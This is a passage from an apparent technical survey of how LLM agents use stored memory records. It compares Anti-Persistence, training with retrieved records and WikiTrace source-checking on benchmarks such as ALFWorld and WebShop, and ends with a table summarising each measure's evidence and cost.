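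A more direct test kept the design the same but stored the guidance for later tasks. This lowered Llama-4-Scout's success from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. Qwen3-Coder-Next lost 3.3 and 6.7 points on the same benchmarks. In a separate WebShop test, having GPT-5.5 check each new rule raised the success of an agent that relied on stored rules from 38.7% to 46.0%, but adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence still lowered its success from 56.0% to 44.0%.

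Part of this advantage may come from the researchers choosing the default settings after seeing how they performed on the test tasks. They varied four settings with Qwen3-Coder-Next, apparently on the same test tasks as the main comparison, and the default value did best each time. One setting controls how fast old outcomes lose weight. Changing it from 0.998 to 1, so that they never lose weight, cut the success rate on ALFWorld from 96.0% to 88.7%, compared with 84.4% for the agent that retrieved raw runs.

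They also report that Anti-Persistence made the fewest model calls on average, about 9.3 per task compared with 9.5 for raw runs. This small reduction came mainly from Llama-4-Scout, and Anti-Persistence needed more calls than raw runs in five of the nine combinations.

In the earlier example, the agent would never have stored the rule "Refund damaged parcels without checking the delivery date", so one mistaken inference would have had less chance to spread. But the manager's exception would still be in the bank, and the agent could infer the same rule whenever it retrieved that conversation. The design also doesn't limit how much any one of the five runs contributes to the guidance.

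### Training the model to use its records

A designer who can retrain the model can teach it to make better use of what it retrieves. Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues trained small models on easier types of task, with two retrieved runs in each training prompt. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. They then tested the models on harder types of task that were not in the training data, and let them retrieve past runs of those types. The table shows success on the hard ALFWorld tasks.

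| Model | Records, no training | Training, no records | Records only when tested | Records in training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 47.5% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.5% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 70.5% | 21.3% | 70.5% | 90.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 73.8% |

Training with records helped all three models far more than adding records afterwards. The gains were smaller on ScienceWorld, where Gemma gained nothing. Each test used only about 60 tasks, but the largest differences on ALFWorld are too big to be due to chance. The main drawbacks are that training with records requires access to the model's weights and uses longer prompts during training.

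This training probably makes an agent more dependent on its records. When the bank was empty in further ALFWorld tests, Ministral lost its advantage over the model trained without records. But it did more than imitate what it retrieved. It had failed all 61 hard tasks when it first tried them without retrieval, and reading those failed attempts helped it do better on a second try. On ScienceWorld, reading its own attempts made it do worse. None of these tests included a record that looked successful but was wrong for the task, so they don't show whether the training makes a misleading close match more harmful.

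### Checking whether a record applies

The agent can also question a record before following it. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, a system that links every stored lesson to the run it came from and to an explanation of that run. The agent starts with all the lessons and is instructed to look at a lesson's source when the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

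The researchers first examined 355 runs in which agents with various memory systems failed tasks that they had solved three times without memory. A language model classified 52% of these failures as involving a memory the agent had followed. The memory itself was wrong in 20% of cases. In others, the agent applied a sound lesson to the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. The model found no link to memory in the remaining 48%.

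Across eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent failed tasks that it usually solved without memory. The failure rate was 6.5% with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. It was 9.7% when they reran the agent without memory, so failing one of these tasks with memory is weak evidence that memory caused the failure.

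The judge attributed 13 of WikiTrace's failures to wrong or misapplied lessons, compared with 26 failures for the agent given only lessons. But that agent also wasn't instructed to check the lessons. WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent never opened a source, so the instruction, or chance, may explain part of the improvement.

Checking a record against its source conversation can reduce dependence on that record by giving the agent a reason to reject it. Filtering out weak matches wouldn't remove the refund case, which scores 0.97. If the source conversation showed that the manager had approved a late refund as a favour, the agent could see that the case didn't apply. If nobody wrote down the reason, the refund would look ordinary. Checking also takes time, and WikiTrace's starting prompt grows with the memory bank. At up to three lessons per run, 1,000 stored conversations could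 produce 3,000 lessons to read before each task.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Price | Does it reduce dependence on one record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict filter on storage | Copying the agent's own mistakes | Health-record agent 13.0% to 38.9%, driving agent 32.5% to 50.9% | Correct answers or human review | No, it makes the record better |
| Deletion by results | Records that often lead to failure | Gains of 1 to 4 points with a strict evaluator, a loss of 8 for the network agent with a coarse one | A reliable evaluator and several uses of each record | No, and a smaller bank can increase it |
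| More records | Having only one example to follow | 39.3% to 64.2% from one to four records, but 96.0% to 91.3% from five to ten in another test | Longer prompts and more distraction | Yes in an equal vote, uncertain in a language model |
| Merging copies or favouring variety | One case filling several places | Answer quality 49.0 to 52.2 with merging | Possible loss of independent evidence | It limits the pull of copies, but the remaining record matters more |
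| Ranking by outcome | Close matches that don't help | High-utility robot demonstrations beat similar ones | Trial runs or a long history of results | No, it makes the record better |
| Notes for the current task | Copying outdated details | About 51.6% to 62.3% | An extra writing step for each task | No, the agent still uses one record |
| Anti-Persistence | Faulty rules that last across tasks | Average success of 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw runs | New guidance for many tasks | It limits the spread of a rule, but its effect within one task is uncertain |
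| Training with records | Poor use of good records | Ministral on hard ALFWorld tasks, 67.2% to 88.5% | Access to the model and longer training prompts | No, and it may increase it |
| Checking the source | Wrong or misapplied lessons | Average score 87.0 to 90.2 | Extra reading and a prompt that grows with the bank | Yes, if the source reveals the problem |
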